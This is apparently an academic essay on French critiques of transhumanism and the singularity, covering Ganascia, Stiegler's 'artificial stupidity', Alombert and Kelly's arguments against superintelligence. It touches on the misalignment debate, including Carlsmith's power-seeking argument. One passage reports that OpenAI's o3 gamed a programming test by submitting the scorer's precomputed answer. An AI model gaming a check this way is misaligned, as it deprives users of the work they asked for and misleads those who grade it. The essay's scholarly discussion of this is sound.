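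### Ganascia's case against the singularity

Some scientists made a separate complaint, that the singularity was unscientific. One can approve of enhancement and still think that Kurzweil's curves prove nothing. *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017) gives the fullest French version of this complaint.

Ganascia begins with Moore's law, the observation that transistor numbers double about every two years. It describes what the industry has achieved so far, and silicon components cannot shrink for ever. Faster calculation also does not by itself amount to intelligence. Kurzweil defends his forecast by extending the curve to other kinds of hardware and back through the whole history of life, but that history includes mass extinctions and long periods without obvious progress. Ganascia also sees a contradiction in the forecast, since it uses past regularity to predict a moment when regularity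 will break down.

The last point is the weakest. Kurzweil's curve is smooth, but what people can do and foresee along it changes abruptly, just as water that warms at a steady rate still boils. The remarks about silicon and the history of life are better because they remove his reason for expecting the curve to continue.

Ganascia then compares the singularity with gnosticism. The Gnostics of the first Christian centuries believed that a clumsy or malevolent lesser god had botched creation, and that knowledge would free the spirit from it. Ganascia finds the same pattern in the hope that technology will correct nature's mistakes and release minds from their bodies after a break in time. He also borrows the word "pseudomorphosis" from mineralogy, where it describes a crystal keeping its outer shape while another substance replaces the original. He thinks something similar has happened to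 the term "artificial intelligence". In his article for The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he explains that the founders of the field wanted to simulate separate faculties such as learning and perception. "Strong AI" keeps the name but refers to an artificial being that would compete with humans.

Besnier also makes the gnostic comparison, which suits Kurzweil well but is weaker as a criticism of Good or Yudkowsky, because the machine they describe doesn't redeem anyone. Such likenesses are also easy to find. In *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, a review of Ganascia's book, the neurobiologist Ben-Ari (2017) was struck by the parallel with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world. If a doctrine resembles both the Gnostics and the churches that condemned them, it may resemble religion only in a very general way.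 Critics are also not the only ones who use theological language. Kammerer (2013) argued in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique* that even an atheist and materialist should take seriously the possibility that a godlike being will one day exist.

The book's most influential charge is that technology firms behave like a *pompier pyromane*, a fireman who lights fires, because their leaders warn the public about what they themselves are building. Ganascia suspects that the warnings draw attention away from a political ambition, since the firms are taking over functions that used to belong to states. In La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he contrasts democratic states, which have territories and strict rules, with digital powers that need not account for their actions. Leroux and Larivée (2025) adopt the charge in *Les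 promesses de la singularité technologique* and add that warnings help a company look respectable if something goes wrong. A self-serving warning can still be true, however, and the charge fits Elon Musk better than I. J. Good, who had no AI company in 1965.

### How his technical claims have fared

Ganascia was largely right about Moore's law. Chipmakers have found it harder and harder to shrink components, though Leroux and Larivée recount that in 2022 the head of Nvidia declared the law finished and the head of Intel, within days, declared it alive, each with an interest in the answer. But the computation used for AI kept growing because companies bought far more chips and ran them in parallel. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, compared with about 1.4-fold a year for a doubling every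 two years.

Later progress has weakened his 2018 dismissal of general AI as the product of "a fertile imagination" inspired by science fiction. At the time, most AI successes were programs that did one thing, such as playing Go or spotting melanomas. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported that language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and models of this type also translate and write software. These results show that it was reasonable to forecast generality, though not that an intelligence explosion will follow. Leroux and Larivée still wrote in 2025 that current AI cannot generalize outside its field, and supported the point with a 2019 comparison between neural networks and a two-year-old.

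In the *Courier* article, Ganascia writes that machines are overtaking people's cognitive faculties in most fields. But he denies that they threaten humanity, because they have no will and "remain subjugated to the objectives that we have assigned to them". This is the claim that matters most for the argument about control. In June 2025 METR, a Californian organization that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Asked to make a calculation run faster, it found the answer the scoring program had already computed and submitted that instead. When METR asked ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, the model answered no every time.

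Ganascia could reply that people had written the scoring rule and the machine had followed it. That is true, and o3 needed no will of its own to cheat. But the users had also assigned the objective of producing a faster program, and o3 did not achieve it. In his sentence, Ganascia treats the scoring rule and the users' objective as the same thing, but the argument about misalignment concerns cases where they differ.

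His forecast that machines will not suddenly seize power has held so far. So has Kurzweil's, which isn't due until 2045. (Leroux and Larivée say that Kurzweil has moved the singularity to 2030, but his book of 2024 keeps the old date.)

### AI risk seen through transhumanism

Lacroix's visit to Yudkowsky in Berkeley shows how the subjects became mixed. Lacroix had read him on the need for "friendly" AI, a worry about machines whose goals nobody knows how to specify, but explained the danger in terms of eugenics. Lacroix reasoned that a society without old or disabled people would be more efficient, so a machine that optimized society might carry out drastic selections.

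Lacroix then asked whether the solution was to program in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Yudkowsky said no, because an Athenian of the fourth century BC would have written laws that allowed slavery, and our own rules may look just as bad in two thousand years. He said the machine should instead follow what people at any given time believe to be good. Lacroix asked what would happen if a totalitarian society agreed on genocide, which is a central question in the control problem. In the article, however, Yudkowsky goes on to discuss uploaded minds, telepathic sex between them, the colonization of galaxies and the medal he wears because he has paid to have his body frozen. Readers could understandably take the whole discussion to be about immortality.

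Other French publications also grouped these ideas together. Dominique Lecourt's foreword to Rey's lecture moves within a page from the defeat of death to conscious machines that would replace us and masters produced by genetic engineering. André Comte-Sponville, introducing Besnier, coined "cybereugenics" for the whole programme. The journalists Perragin and Renouard go directly from Musk's fear of AI to transhumanism and then to the singularity. Google was included because it had hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012.

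The association was understandable, but it affected how French readers interpreted warnings about extinction. Rey discusses an article in which Bostrom considers four futures for humanity and judges extinction and a posthuman condition the most likely in the long run. Rey concludes that transhumanism is a "technological survivalism" presented as the only escape. On this reading, the risk of extinction is used to promote transhumanism, and someone who rejects transhumanism has no reason to examine the risk. Yet Bostrom's warning about a superintelligence with the wrong goals is just as much a reason not to build one.

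### The dispute since 2023

ChatGPT moved the controversy away from immortality. In 2023 the weekly Le Point arranged a debate between the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who dismissed the letter as doom-mongering. Alexandre published a version of *La Guerre des intelligences* for the age of ChatGPT the same year. Ganascia has not changed his position, and Visionary Marketing's *General Artificial Intelligence (AGI), Myth or Reality?* (2024) concludes from an interview with him that people should fear the humans behind the machines more than the machines.

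Critics have shifted their emphasis towards work and the economy. Fauvel (2024), in *Le transhumanisme au service de l'idéologie du travail*, argues that enhancement teaches people to treat their bodies and minds as capital they must keep upgrading to stay employable. He points out that life expectancy and alienation can rise together, which answers transhumanism's promoters without disputing their biological claims. Alombert has become one of the most visible heirs to the philosophical side of the critique. In 2026 the journal *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique* interviewed her with the economist Gaël Giraud for an issue on AI (Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau, 2026, *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud*).

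Some French advocates who don't promise longer lives now also warn about losing control of AI, among them the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, founded in Paris in 2024. When the review Le Grand Continent presented the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's appeal not to cross the threshold of superintelligence, it reported that the leading figure of the neoreactionary "Dark Enlightenment" movement had also shared his thesis online.

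## Stiegler's reading of transhumanism as ideology and nihilism

Besnier and Testart opposed transhumanism because they wanted to protect something in human beings from technology. Stiegler could not make that objection, since he held that humans have been making themselves with artificial organs since the first flint tools. He instead attacked transhumanism as a kind of marketing that thrives when people no longer expect a future of their own.

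Stiegler's most explicit statements on transhumanism come from his lecture courses at Nanjing University, published as *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019* (Stiegler, 2020). In the 2016 course, he calls it "a new ideology" and a new kind of marketing with its own university, Singularity University. The singularity appears in the passage only in that name, and he doesn't discuss whether machines could improve themselves. In a 2018 lecture on brain implants, he calls transhumanism "storytelling" that tries to legitimize letting the market decide how human beings develop.

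These remarks are brief, and much of the reasoning behind them comes from lectures and essays on other subjects. The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. New techniques change a society before its laws, schools and customs can adjust.
2. People normally respond, after a difficult period, with new knowledge and new rules.
3. Disruption removes the time they need for that response.
4. Without it, they lose the shared expectations that would give them a future to work for.
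5. Transhumanism sells them a future in place of the missing one and leaves the market to choose what it contains.

### How one epoch gives way to another

Stiegler took the opening steps of his argument from Bertrand Gille, a French historian of technology. Gille thought that the techniques of a period form a system around a dominant one, such as the steam engine, and that law, education and political organization adjust to it. When the techniques change, the institutions no longer fit, and Gille connected these mismatches with revolutions, civil wars and wars of religion. Since the end of the eighteenth century, industrial techniques have changed faster and faster, so institutions constantly lag behind.

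Stiegler calls the full process of shock and response a "doubly epokhal redoubling". "Epokhal" plays on the Greek *epokhē*, the philosophical term for a suspension of belief and the origin of the word "epoch". A new technique first suspends people's habits and beliefs. They then develop new knowledge, customs and institutions around it, which begins a new epoch. Printing went through both stages. It broke the hold of those who had controlled the copying of books, but scholars across Europe also built the Republic of Letters around it. Stiegler thinks the knowledge that started the industrial revolution depended on print.

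In Nanjing, Stiegler defined "disruption" as the strategic use of technological speed to create "legal and theoretical vacuums". Uber's history in France fits this definition. The company began carrying passengers in Paris in 2011, and France's highest civil court first ruled that one of its drivers was an employee in 2020. By then Uber had operated for more than eight years on its own interpretation of the law. In a January 2017 seminar, Stiegler described disruption as "the extreme stage of rationalization", with only the unknown beyond it.

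But institutions have often been late. British cotton mills employed children for more than half a century before Parliament appointed factory inspectors in 1833. In a 2015 essay included in *The Neganthropocene*, Stiegler (2018) considers a version of this objection. He recalls Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age when it is nearly over. He accepts that thought has always come late but says that this is now unsustainable and that people need a politics of technology in advance.

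Stiegler doesn't prove that the second stage has stopped happening. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, eleven years after the first iPhone, which was a slow response but quicker than the introduction of factory inspectors. He also can't consistently say that the second stage has become impossible, because all his proposals depend on people still being able to bring it about. The defensible version of the third step is that the next technique now tends to arrive before people have finished responding to the last one.

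### Living without an epoch

Stiegler calls the result "absence of epoch", in which the old way of life has gone and no new one has formed. Hörl calls this condition an "un-time" in *Im Epochenlosen*.

People in such a period lack what Stiegler calls "protention", a term he took from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Someone listening to a tune expects the next note before it sounds, and this expectation is part of hearing it as a tune. Stiegler extends the idea to societies, whose members share expectations about what training will lead to or what their children will inherit. He also distinguishes *devenir* (becoming), which is what will happen if present tendencies continue, from *avenir* (future), which those tendencies would not produce by themselves and which people have to want and bring about.

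In *The Age of Disruption*, Stiegler quotes Florian, a fifteen-year-old who says that people his age have stopped dreaming of a family, a trade or ideals because they are sure they will be the last generation, or one of the last. Erkan (2019) notes in *Societies of Disindividuated Hyper-Control* that the book also discusses the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2002 massacre in Nanterre and the Charlie Hebdo shooting. One teenager and a few atrocities can't show how common despair is. Better evidence comes from a survey published in 2021 by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, in which 56 per cent of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries agreed that humanity was doomed. This strongly supports Florian's account, but the survey was about climate change, so it doesn't show that the speed of technology caused the despair.

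### Accomplished nihilism

In a lecture at Durham University, Stiegler (2015) said that the Anthropocene "amounts to accomplished nihilism". The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity has become the main force changing the planet. For Nietzsche, nihilism means that the highest values lose their value, so that people who ask what their lives are for no longer find an answer. Stiegler emphasizes the levelling of values, and by "accomplished" he means that this levelling is complete.

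An online platform can rank a lullaby, a philosophy lecture and a video of a street fight by how long each keeps people watching. On that scale they differ only in quantity, and nothing makes the lullaby worth protecting if people watch the fight for longer. In the Nanjing lectures, Stiegler says that people treat whatever they love as beyond calculation, and that without such attachments they lose their loyalty to one another, then their trust, and finally financial credit. He attributed the 2008 crash partly to this loss. In an obituary, Gerald Moore (2020) writes that Stiegler diagnosed an era slipping into nihilism because of the speed of change.

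In Durham, Stiegler called for a "transvaluation", Nietzsche's word for changing the standard by which people judge values, though he admitted he was not using it in Nietzsche's strict sense. The new standard, which he expressed in terms of entropy, would be how far an activity creates order and diversity instead of using them up.

The Durham passage is about the Anthropocene and doesn't mention transhumanism. In *The Neganthropocene*, Stiegler writes that the absence of epoch "accomplishes nihilism", but he is discussing disruption and the idea of a "post-truth" age. In Nanjing he does mention transhumanism, which he calls an ideology, marketing and storytelling. The charge that transhumanism is nihilistic is therefore an inference. He says that disruption accomplishes nihilism and that the transhumanist project radicalizes disruption, so he would presumably call the project nihilistic too.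 The inference is reasonable, but it makes the charge mainly about the economy transhumanists want to extend, not their attitude to life.

Stiegler also uses "nihilism" to mean treating whatever doesn't last as if it were nothing. He called the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's claim that man does nothing except break down structures until they can no longer be put together "profoundly nihilistic" for this reason. It would be the same mistake to think a life of eighty years worthless because it ends. Although this sense of the word might seem to fit transhumanists better, Bostrom's fable about the dragon depends on the opposite view, since the people in it kill the dragon because the short lives it takes were worth having.

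### What Stiegler means by ideology

In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels argued that the class that controls material production also controls the production of ideas and presents its own interests as everyone's. Stiegler reads the book as the first account of exosomatization, because it describes human beings as making themselves by making their means of life. Animals evolve through natural selection, but people have to select their artificial organs and can use different criteria to do so. In Nanjing, he said that the definition of ideology should be reconsidered from this standpoint. Judging by how he uses the word, an ideology hides the fact that somebody is making the selection, or presents one criterion as the only one possible.

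An ideology in Stiegler's sense can include true statements. The prediction that memory implants will work, for example, may be correct, but the suggestion that sales figures should decide which implants people get is ideological.

His best example is the journalist and businessman Chris Anderson, who argued in 2008 that with enough data, science could do without theories. Stiegler takes him to mean that machines have taken over theoretical knowledge and that nobody can do anything about it. He points out that Anderson has libertarian views and a business interest in this conclusion. In Durham he also argued that the conclusion is false, because an automated system only continues what people have already put into it and so fails if nobody is left who can question it. He cites Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who had to explain the financial crash to Congress in October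 2008 and said that the banks' risk models had relied on data from two decades of prosperity.

The fifth step has less support. Singularity University did sell courses to executives, so "marketing" was partly literal. But Stiegler doesn't show that people turn to transhumanism because they have lost hope. They could equally be unusually hopeful. Daniel Ross, who translated the lectures, makes the broader claim in the interview *Technics Time and the Internation* that transhumanism, accelerationism and disruption can all be understood as ideologies that deny thinking could still counter the direction of technology. This fits Anderson well but Bostrom less so, since he has spent much of his career asking people to think before they build.

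### Why he cannot object to enhancement

Derrida argued in 1968 that even philosophers who wrote against humanism still put man at the centre. Alombert (2016), in *Des «fins de l'homme» à l'«invention de l'homme»*, presents Stiegler as continuing this work. On this reading, Stiegler cannot defend a fixed human essence against the engineers.

Stiegler's own example is reading. Children are not born with a brain region for it, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has shown that learning to read takes over circuits that evolved for other purposes. Stiegler concludes that books have been reorganizing brains for as long as people have read them, and that the brain has always "augmented" itself in this way. He thinks an implant is new because a company makes a piece of memory to an industrial standard and puts it inside the brain.

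He therefore calls his reasons for rejecting the market's criterion "not ethical but systemic". He argues that a market selects whatever is profitable and, because it compares everything by calculation, reduces the variety of ways people think. The 2015 essay adds that the market now often selects techniques purely for speculation, without waiting for a profit. Stiegler wrote that essay in reply to a manifesto by two left-wing writers, and e-flux reports that he considered their battle between left and right obsolete. Likewise, he thought that both "progressive" and "conservative" attitudes to surrogate motherhood and genetically modified organisms denied that something new had happened. He also considered the rejection of technology an illusion.

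He says he would accept a neurotechnology industry provided it was dedicated to improving "the conditions of rationality", which depend on schools, archives and languages as well as on brains. This puts him closer to Ferry, who wanted to regulate enhancement case by case, than to the opponents who wanted to refuse it.

### A transhumanist who agrees with him

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the American sociologist James Hughes, a former director of the World Transhumanist Association, argues that governments should regulate enhancements for safety and make them available to everyone. A transhumanist like Hughes could accept that humans have always depended on prostheses and that the market alone should not choose them. The Association française transhumaniste also looks to public health systems. According to Rey, transhumanism in practice includes steering public policy and research funding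 towards the technologies it favours. Transhumanism as such therefore does not leave the choice to the market alone. Stiegler's criticism does apply to Singularity University and to Alexandre's argument that countries must enhance their citizens or fall behind.

Stiegler could reply that public provision is not enough. A health service might give everyone the same implant because it raises test scores, and this would make people more alike than a market with several competing products would. That is a good answer, but it means his real complaint is about calculation, which governments use as well as companies. He therefore needs a different criterion. He proposes negentropy as "the value of values", but a health minister could not use it to choose between two implants. Stiegler admitted in Durham that the problem was how to measure it, and that what looks entropic from one angle looks negentropic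 from another.

Stiegler answers in the same lecture that knowledge always involves people defining together what counts as negentropic in their field. In practice, doctors, teachers and users would have to discuss an implant and try it out before anyone sold it widely. Hughes could agree to that. The two would then disagree only about how long to wait, and someone dying of a disease the implant might cure has a strong reason to want a short wait.

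### The charge of dogmatism

Critics have argued that Stiegler was more certain in his later work than his arguments justified. In *Bernard Stiegler : lost in disruption ?*, the historian Alexandre Moatti (2017) counts more than thirty books since 1994 and three hundred online videos in eight years. He accepts that Stiegler may have built a real body of philosophy, but thinks that for the previous five years his public statements had been closer to ideology than to rational thought and had relied on the earlier books for their authority. In Moatti's view, Stiegler used words such as "disruption" and "protention" as rallying cries and stretched his analogies too far.

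Moore, a former collaborator of Stiegler's, makes a similar complaint in *Crediting Stiegler* (2024), his introduction to a journal issue on Stiegler. He finds it odd that Stiegler attacked computational capitalism for its blind certainty yet was so sure of himself. He cites two contributors to the issue. David-François Sebbah hears an "almost oracular tone" in the later books. Jean-Hugues Barthélémy thinks that from about 2010 Stiegler kept coining terms, such as "neganthropy", without developing them into concepts.

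The passages on transhumanism support these critics. A few lines after introducing the subject, Stiegler calls the market's criterion "absolutely illegitimate" and says it leads "inevitably" to more entropy. But one can state the first three steps of his argument without his coined words, and historians can test them. *Daring to Hope for the Improbable*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, likewise finds the analysis in *The Age of Disruption* "intricate and brilliant" where the rhetoric is more restrained.

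Stiegler denied that he was a catastrophist. In his introduction to *The Neganthropocene*, Ross observes that people have also accused climate scientists of prophesying doom. The comparison is limited, because climate scientists publish models that others can check. Moore offers a more personal defence, using an example from Bateson that Stiegler often cited, the alcoholic who can't give up drinking because it has become part of who he is. Moore suggests that Stiegler, exhausted, may have clung to his certainties in a similar way. He rightly adds that this doesn't mean Stiegler became wrong, but his defence offers no support for Stiegler's claims.

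Stiegler also offered a future that he could not show to be likely. Moore quotes him as saying that the Neganthropocene, his name for the age that should follow the Anthropocene, had "no chance of being realized" except by a miracle, and that it required unconditional belief. Transhumanists at least claim that trends support their predictions. Stiegler would have said that people had to make his future for themselves and could not buy it.

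He tried to start making it in Plaine Commune, a group of towns north of Paris, where academics worked with families, businesses and community groups on local problems. Moore reports that Stiegler privately called the project a failure and blamed poor funding and politicians' short-term electoral concerns. Its most visible part is a clinic where the child psychiatrist Marie-Claude Bossière works with families whose young children spend too much time on screens. The clinic found that parents often handed over a tablet because they were exhausted, and one of its more notable achievements was a local babysitting network. It was a small example of Stiegler's second stage, in which people who live with a technique work out how to take care of one another around it.

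## Artificial stupidity as a counter-concept to superintelligence

When people fail to take this kind of care, Stiegler calls the result stupidity, and he calls it artificial stupidity when automated systems help to cause it. The term describes people and institutions rather than the machines, so a school could become stupid in this sense even while using software that answers every question correctly.

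### Stupidity before AI

The French word *bêtise* comes from *bête*, meaning "animal", and can mean either stupidity or a stupid act. Gilles Deleuze gave it a philosophical sense in *Difference and Repetition* (1968), where he separates stupidity from error. He remarks that teachers seldom find outright falsehoods in homework and instead find pointless comments, badly posed problems and banalities that the pupil takes for profundities. So an essay can be stupid even if every sentence in it is true, and making a chatbot more accurate would not necessarily make its essays less stupid.

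Stiegler took up the concept in *États de choc* (*States of Shock*, 2012). Mróz (2019), in *The Pharmacological Significance of Mechanical Intelligence and Artificial Stupidity*, translates a passage in which Stiegler calls cowardice the supreme form of stupidity, because people excuse their laziness by saying that nothing can be done. Stiegler thinks it equally stupid to believe that anyone could abolish stupidity for good. He compares the fight against it to Sisyphus's labour, pushing his rock uphill knowing that it will roll back. He also criticizes Derrida for holding that stupidity always wins.

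In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler says that the shock of a new technique always stupefies people for a while. He calls it "systemic stupidity" when the economy depends on this stupefaction. He borrows Deleuze's contrast between two kinds of repetition. A pianist repeats a passage until she can play it in a new way, while someone who refreshes a news feed for an hour is usually no different afterwards. Stiegler claims that industrial capitalism now depends on the second kind. Digital networks also leave people little time to deliberate, since their signals travel about four million times faster than nerve impulses.

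He distinguishes this from the "functional stupidity" that the management scholars Mats Alvesson and André Spicer described in 2012, in which employees stop reflecting on their assumptions, stop asking for reasons and think only about how to carry out their tasks. It is functional because it spares an organization doubt and conflict, at least until something goes wrong. These employees could still ask questions, whereas in systemic stupidity the decision has already been made by the time anyone could ask.

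Automated share trading is a good test of the difference. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, too fast for investors to discuss what was happening. This fits Stiegler's description, but American regulators then introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. A five-minute pause gives people time to think, so systemic stupidity can have a fairly simple remedy.

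### The Shanghai lecture

In a lecture at the Institute of Ereignis in Shanghai on 23 November, Stiegler (2018) discussed artificial stupidity and superintelligence together. He began from the postulate that "all noetic intelligence is artificial", using "artificial" to mean dependent on artefacts rather than fake or computerized. These artefacts include cave paintings, writing, telescopes and calculating machines. What engineers call AI continues this series, so he doesn't treat human and artificial intelligence as competitors.

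The postulate implies that some intelligence is not noetic. The ancient Greeks called the cunning of a fox or an octopus *metis*. To cover both kinds, Stiegler defines intelligence as "the accomplishment of a goal or an aim" and adds that the goal need not be a conscious representation. (This is close to the thin sense of "goal" in the misalignment argument, which will be a problem for those of his followers who deny that machines have goals.) Noetic intelligence differs in that it has access to consciousness, at least in principle.

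He then claims that only artificial intelligence can become stupid. Natural intelligence "can only fail", which ultimately means that the animal dies. A gull fishes with a body that natural selection has fitted to the task, and if it keeps misjudging its dives, it starves. A trawler's crew fishes with nets and other artificial organs that other people designed, and can use them without knowing how many fish they can catch before the stock collapses. The nets may work perfectly while the crew destroys its own livelihood, as happened off Newfoundland before Canada closed the cod fishery there in 1992. For Stiegler, an artificial organ is a *pharmakon*, so it can make people stupid as well as more intelligent.

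Deleuze had already exempted animals from stupidity, and Derrida questioned the exemption in a 2002 seminar. Biology gives some support to his doubts. In an experiment reported in 1998, Kevin Laland and Kerry Williams trained guppies to take a needlessly long route to food. Untrained fish learned the detour by swimming with them, and later took longer to learn the short route than fish that had been on their own. The guppies had picked up a bad habit from others without any tools, and they survived it. Stiegler could correctly reply that a shoal cannot store its mistakes in machines or multiply their effects, but that is a difference of degree. His argument about AI would still hold if he conceded this, because it concerns what artefacts do to people and doesn't depend on a sharp boundary between people and fish.

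A more serious problem is that Stiegler puts too much into the concept. His examples include functional stupidity, overloaded attention, and "social cooling", in which people become more cautious because they know companies collect data about them. He recalls Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who feared a "fascist ant-state". Ants follow the chemical trails of other ants, and Stiegler thinks platforms similarly use people's data as "digital pheromones" to steer them. He also mentions software from IRCAM, the Paris institute for musical research, that sang the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with only correct notes. He says the result was unbearable, and takes this to show that music needs faults.

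Other writers apply the phrase to the machines themselves. Mróz finds five such uses, including programs that fail at their tasks and programs whose makers add mistakes to make them seem more human. Falk (2020) argues in *Artificial Stupidity* that modern systems suffer from "stupidity of judgement". Lushetich's examples in *Stupidity* include poorly programmed online forms and automated decisions that reduce a complicated case to a few parameters, such as a bank's irrevocable refusal of a loan. The Shanghai lecture has a narrower and more useful definition towards its end, in which artificial stupidity accelerates entropy by destroying knowledge, meaning something that people share and pass on.

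Stiegler did not think algorithms had to have this effect. In the lecture, he calls for a change in "data structures", meaning the form in which a system records what people do, so that algorithms would help people deliberate. He doesn't specify the new structures, but two projects that Alombert recommends give an idea of them. A commercial video platform might record that a user watched for 94 seconds, which nobody can dispute. On Tournesol, users instead compare videos and judge which deserves to be recommended more widely. On Pol.is, they vote on one another's short statements, and the program looks for proposals that win support from opposing groups. Both programs still calculate, but from judgements that other people can dispute. Alombert and colleagues report that France's Conseil national du numérique also proposed making commercial social networks accept outside recommendation algorithms,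 so that the platform's owner would no longer be the only one choosing what people see.

### Kevin Kelly and the ladder of intelligence

The lecture approaches Bostrom only through Kelly's (2017) essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", which lists five assumptions behind the fear of a machine takeover and answers each with a "heresy". The right-hand column below shows how each bears on the misalignment argument.

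| Assumption | Kelly's answer | Does the misalignment argument need the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than us at an exponential rate. | Intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. | No. Machines could improve slowly and only in some respects. |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours. | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either. | Only in part. It needs skill in several important fields. |
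| We can make human intelligence in silicon. | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials. | No. The machine could think in a quite different way. |
| Intelligence can expand without limit. | Its dimensions are finite. | No, but the limits must lie well above human level. |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems. | Intelligence is only one factor in progress. | No, but intelligence must give the machine real power. |

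Kelly's case against a single scale starts from biology. He prefers a diagram by the biologist David Hillis to the older picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top. The diagram is a disk in which life begins at the centre and all living species lie on the rim. Bacteria and humans have equally long lines of successful ancestors, so neither is more evolved than the other. Kelly thinks minds also vary in many directions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than us at most other things. Nobody has found a measure that would correctly rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus.

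Stiegler quotes much of this with approval, but he says that Kelly takes up a thesis of Bostrom's, when Kelly actually mentions Bostrom's graph of intelligence as an example of the mistake. He objects mainly that Kelly puts squirrels and pocket calculators on the same list of minds. A squirrel's memory is in its body, while a calculator is an organ that people have made outside their own bodies. Stiegler also sees nothing mythical in machines that surpass us. He asks why anyone would make a bow and arrow if it were no quicker than a human being.

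Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* replies to Kelly that superintelligence does not require intelligence to be a single scale. It points out that all five of his heresies could be true and machines could still outperform us. Playing centre field in baseball, for example, takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but major-league centre fielders all play it better than the blogger because they are better at each skill.

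Kelly is right that there is no complete ranking of minds. If one mind is superior to another only when it scores higher on every skill, then neither a human nor a squirrel is superior, because the human is better at algebra and the squirrel is better at remembering where it buried its acorns. But the misalignment argument is about a smaller set of skills, those that bring power over other people and the environment, and remembering acorns isn't one of them.

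Carlsmith builds this restriction into his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks whether AI systems could outperform the best humans at tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but says it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets an even lower threshold, requiring only systems that perform many important tasks "at or above human level".

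Kelly's better argument is about trade-offs. An engineer cannot optimize everything at once, and a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none very well. He therefore expects many specialized minds and no general one. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post in reply, grants that no machine can be best at everything. But it argues that a computer need not make the trade-offs that human brains have made to run on little energy and fit through a birth canal. Language models that work in many fields have since weakened Kelly's prediction too.

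Kelly's criticism of "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress, holds up better. No amount of thought will reveal how cells age without experiments on cells, and cellular processes take time. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would transform the world within days. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that raw materials and slow physical processes might be the main obstacle for a self-improving machine at first. The delay would give people longer to react, though it wouldn't ensure that they did.

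Kelly is less dismissive than his title. He puts the probability of a singularity above zero, and he supports work on friendly AI much as he supports watching for asteroids. His essay still undermines the idea that machines will overtake us on a particular day. Princeton CITP likewise expects machines to overtake us gradually, in one dimension after another.

### Alombert and the loss of meaning

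Alombert published the article "Panser la bêtise artificielle" in 2023, punning on *penser* (to think) and *panser* (to dress a wound), and the book *De la bêtise artificielle* in 2025. For her, stupidity is "a collective loss of meaning". It arises because people lose mental capacities they no longer exercise, and because automated texts and images bury whatever is worth reading or seeing. She doesn't think that machines themselves are stupid. In the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine, she says that asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She also objects to the name "artificial intelligence", which she treats in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (2025) as a symptom of the habit of attributing minds to devices.

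Stiegler calls the loss of capacities through disuse "proletarianization". A summary of Alombert's lecture *La bêtise artificielle* (2025) extends the term to writing, speaking and creating. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025) uses another of Stiegler's terms for this loss, "denoetization". The claim that people lose these capacities through disuse needs evidence like that from studies of cognitive offloading, which test what people can do once a tool is no longer there.

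The other cause is Alombert's more distinctive contribution. She opens the book with Deleuze's remark that stupidity is never mute or blind. In the same 1985 interview, he says that people need some solitude and silence in which they might find something to say, rather than more encouragement to express themselves. Alombert and colleagues discuss a large machine-learning conference in 2026 that received so many submissions, many of them machine-generated, that the organizers ran short of reviewers and turned to AI for help. Some researchers then received reviews that quoted sentences that weren't in their papers. Each paper may have looked respectable, but the system for deciding which ones deserved attention had stopped working properly.

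Alombert thinks the damage extends to trust. A fake video can fool only people who still trust videos, but once everyone knows that anything might be fake, people may stop believing genuine recordings too. Such general distrust leaves them unable to settle a disagreement by showing one another evidence, which is a different harm from the false beliefs that misinformation causes.

Such a loss can occur even if every individual benefits. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some people received ideas from a language model before writing a very short story. Readers judged these stories more creative on average than stories written without help, but the assisted stories were also more alike. Testing each writer separately would have shown the improvement but not the loss of variety. The experiment supports the collective part of Alombert's concept, though it is far from showing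 that a whole culture is losing its meaning.

Alombert blames this damage on large companies' control of the technology, but that control explains only part of it. It explains why a music platform might recommend automated songs to avoid paying musicians. It explains the conference less well, because researchers are under pressure to publish, and a model belonging to a public university could write superfluous papers for them just as quickly. Reducing the number of such papers would also mean changing what universities reward.

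### What people stop being able to do

Stiegler and Alombert treat human ability as something that depends on the machines people use, whereas forecasts of superintelligence usually treat it as a fixed level that machines are approaching. Suppose a machine scores 70 on some task and people working without it score 80. If the machine never improves but people lose three points a year because they have stopped practising, it will outscore them within four years. People using the machine might meanwhile score 95, and for most purposes that may be all that matters. But their unaided score matters when the machine fails or when they have to judge its work.

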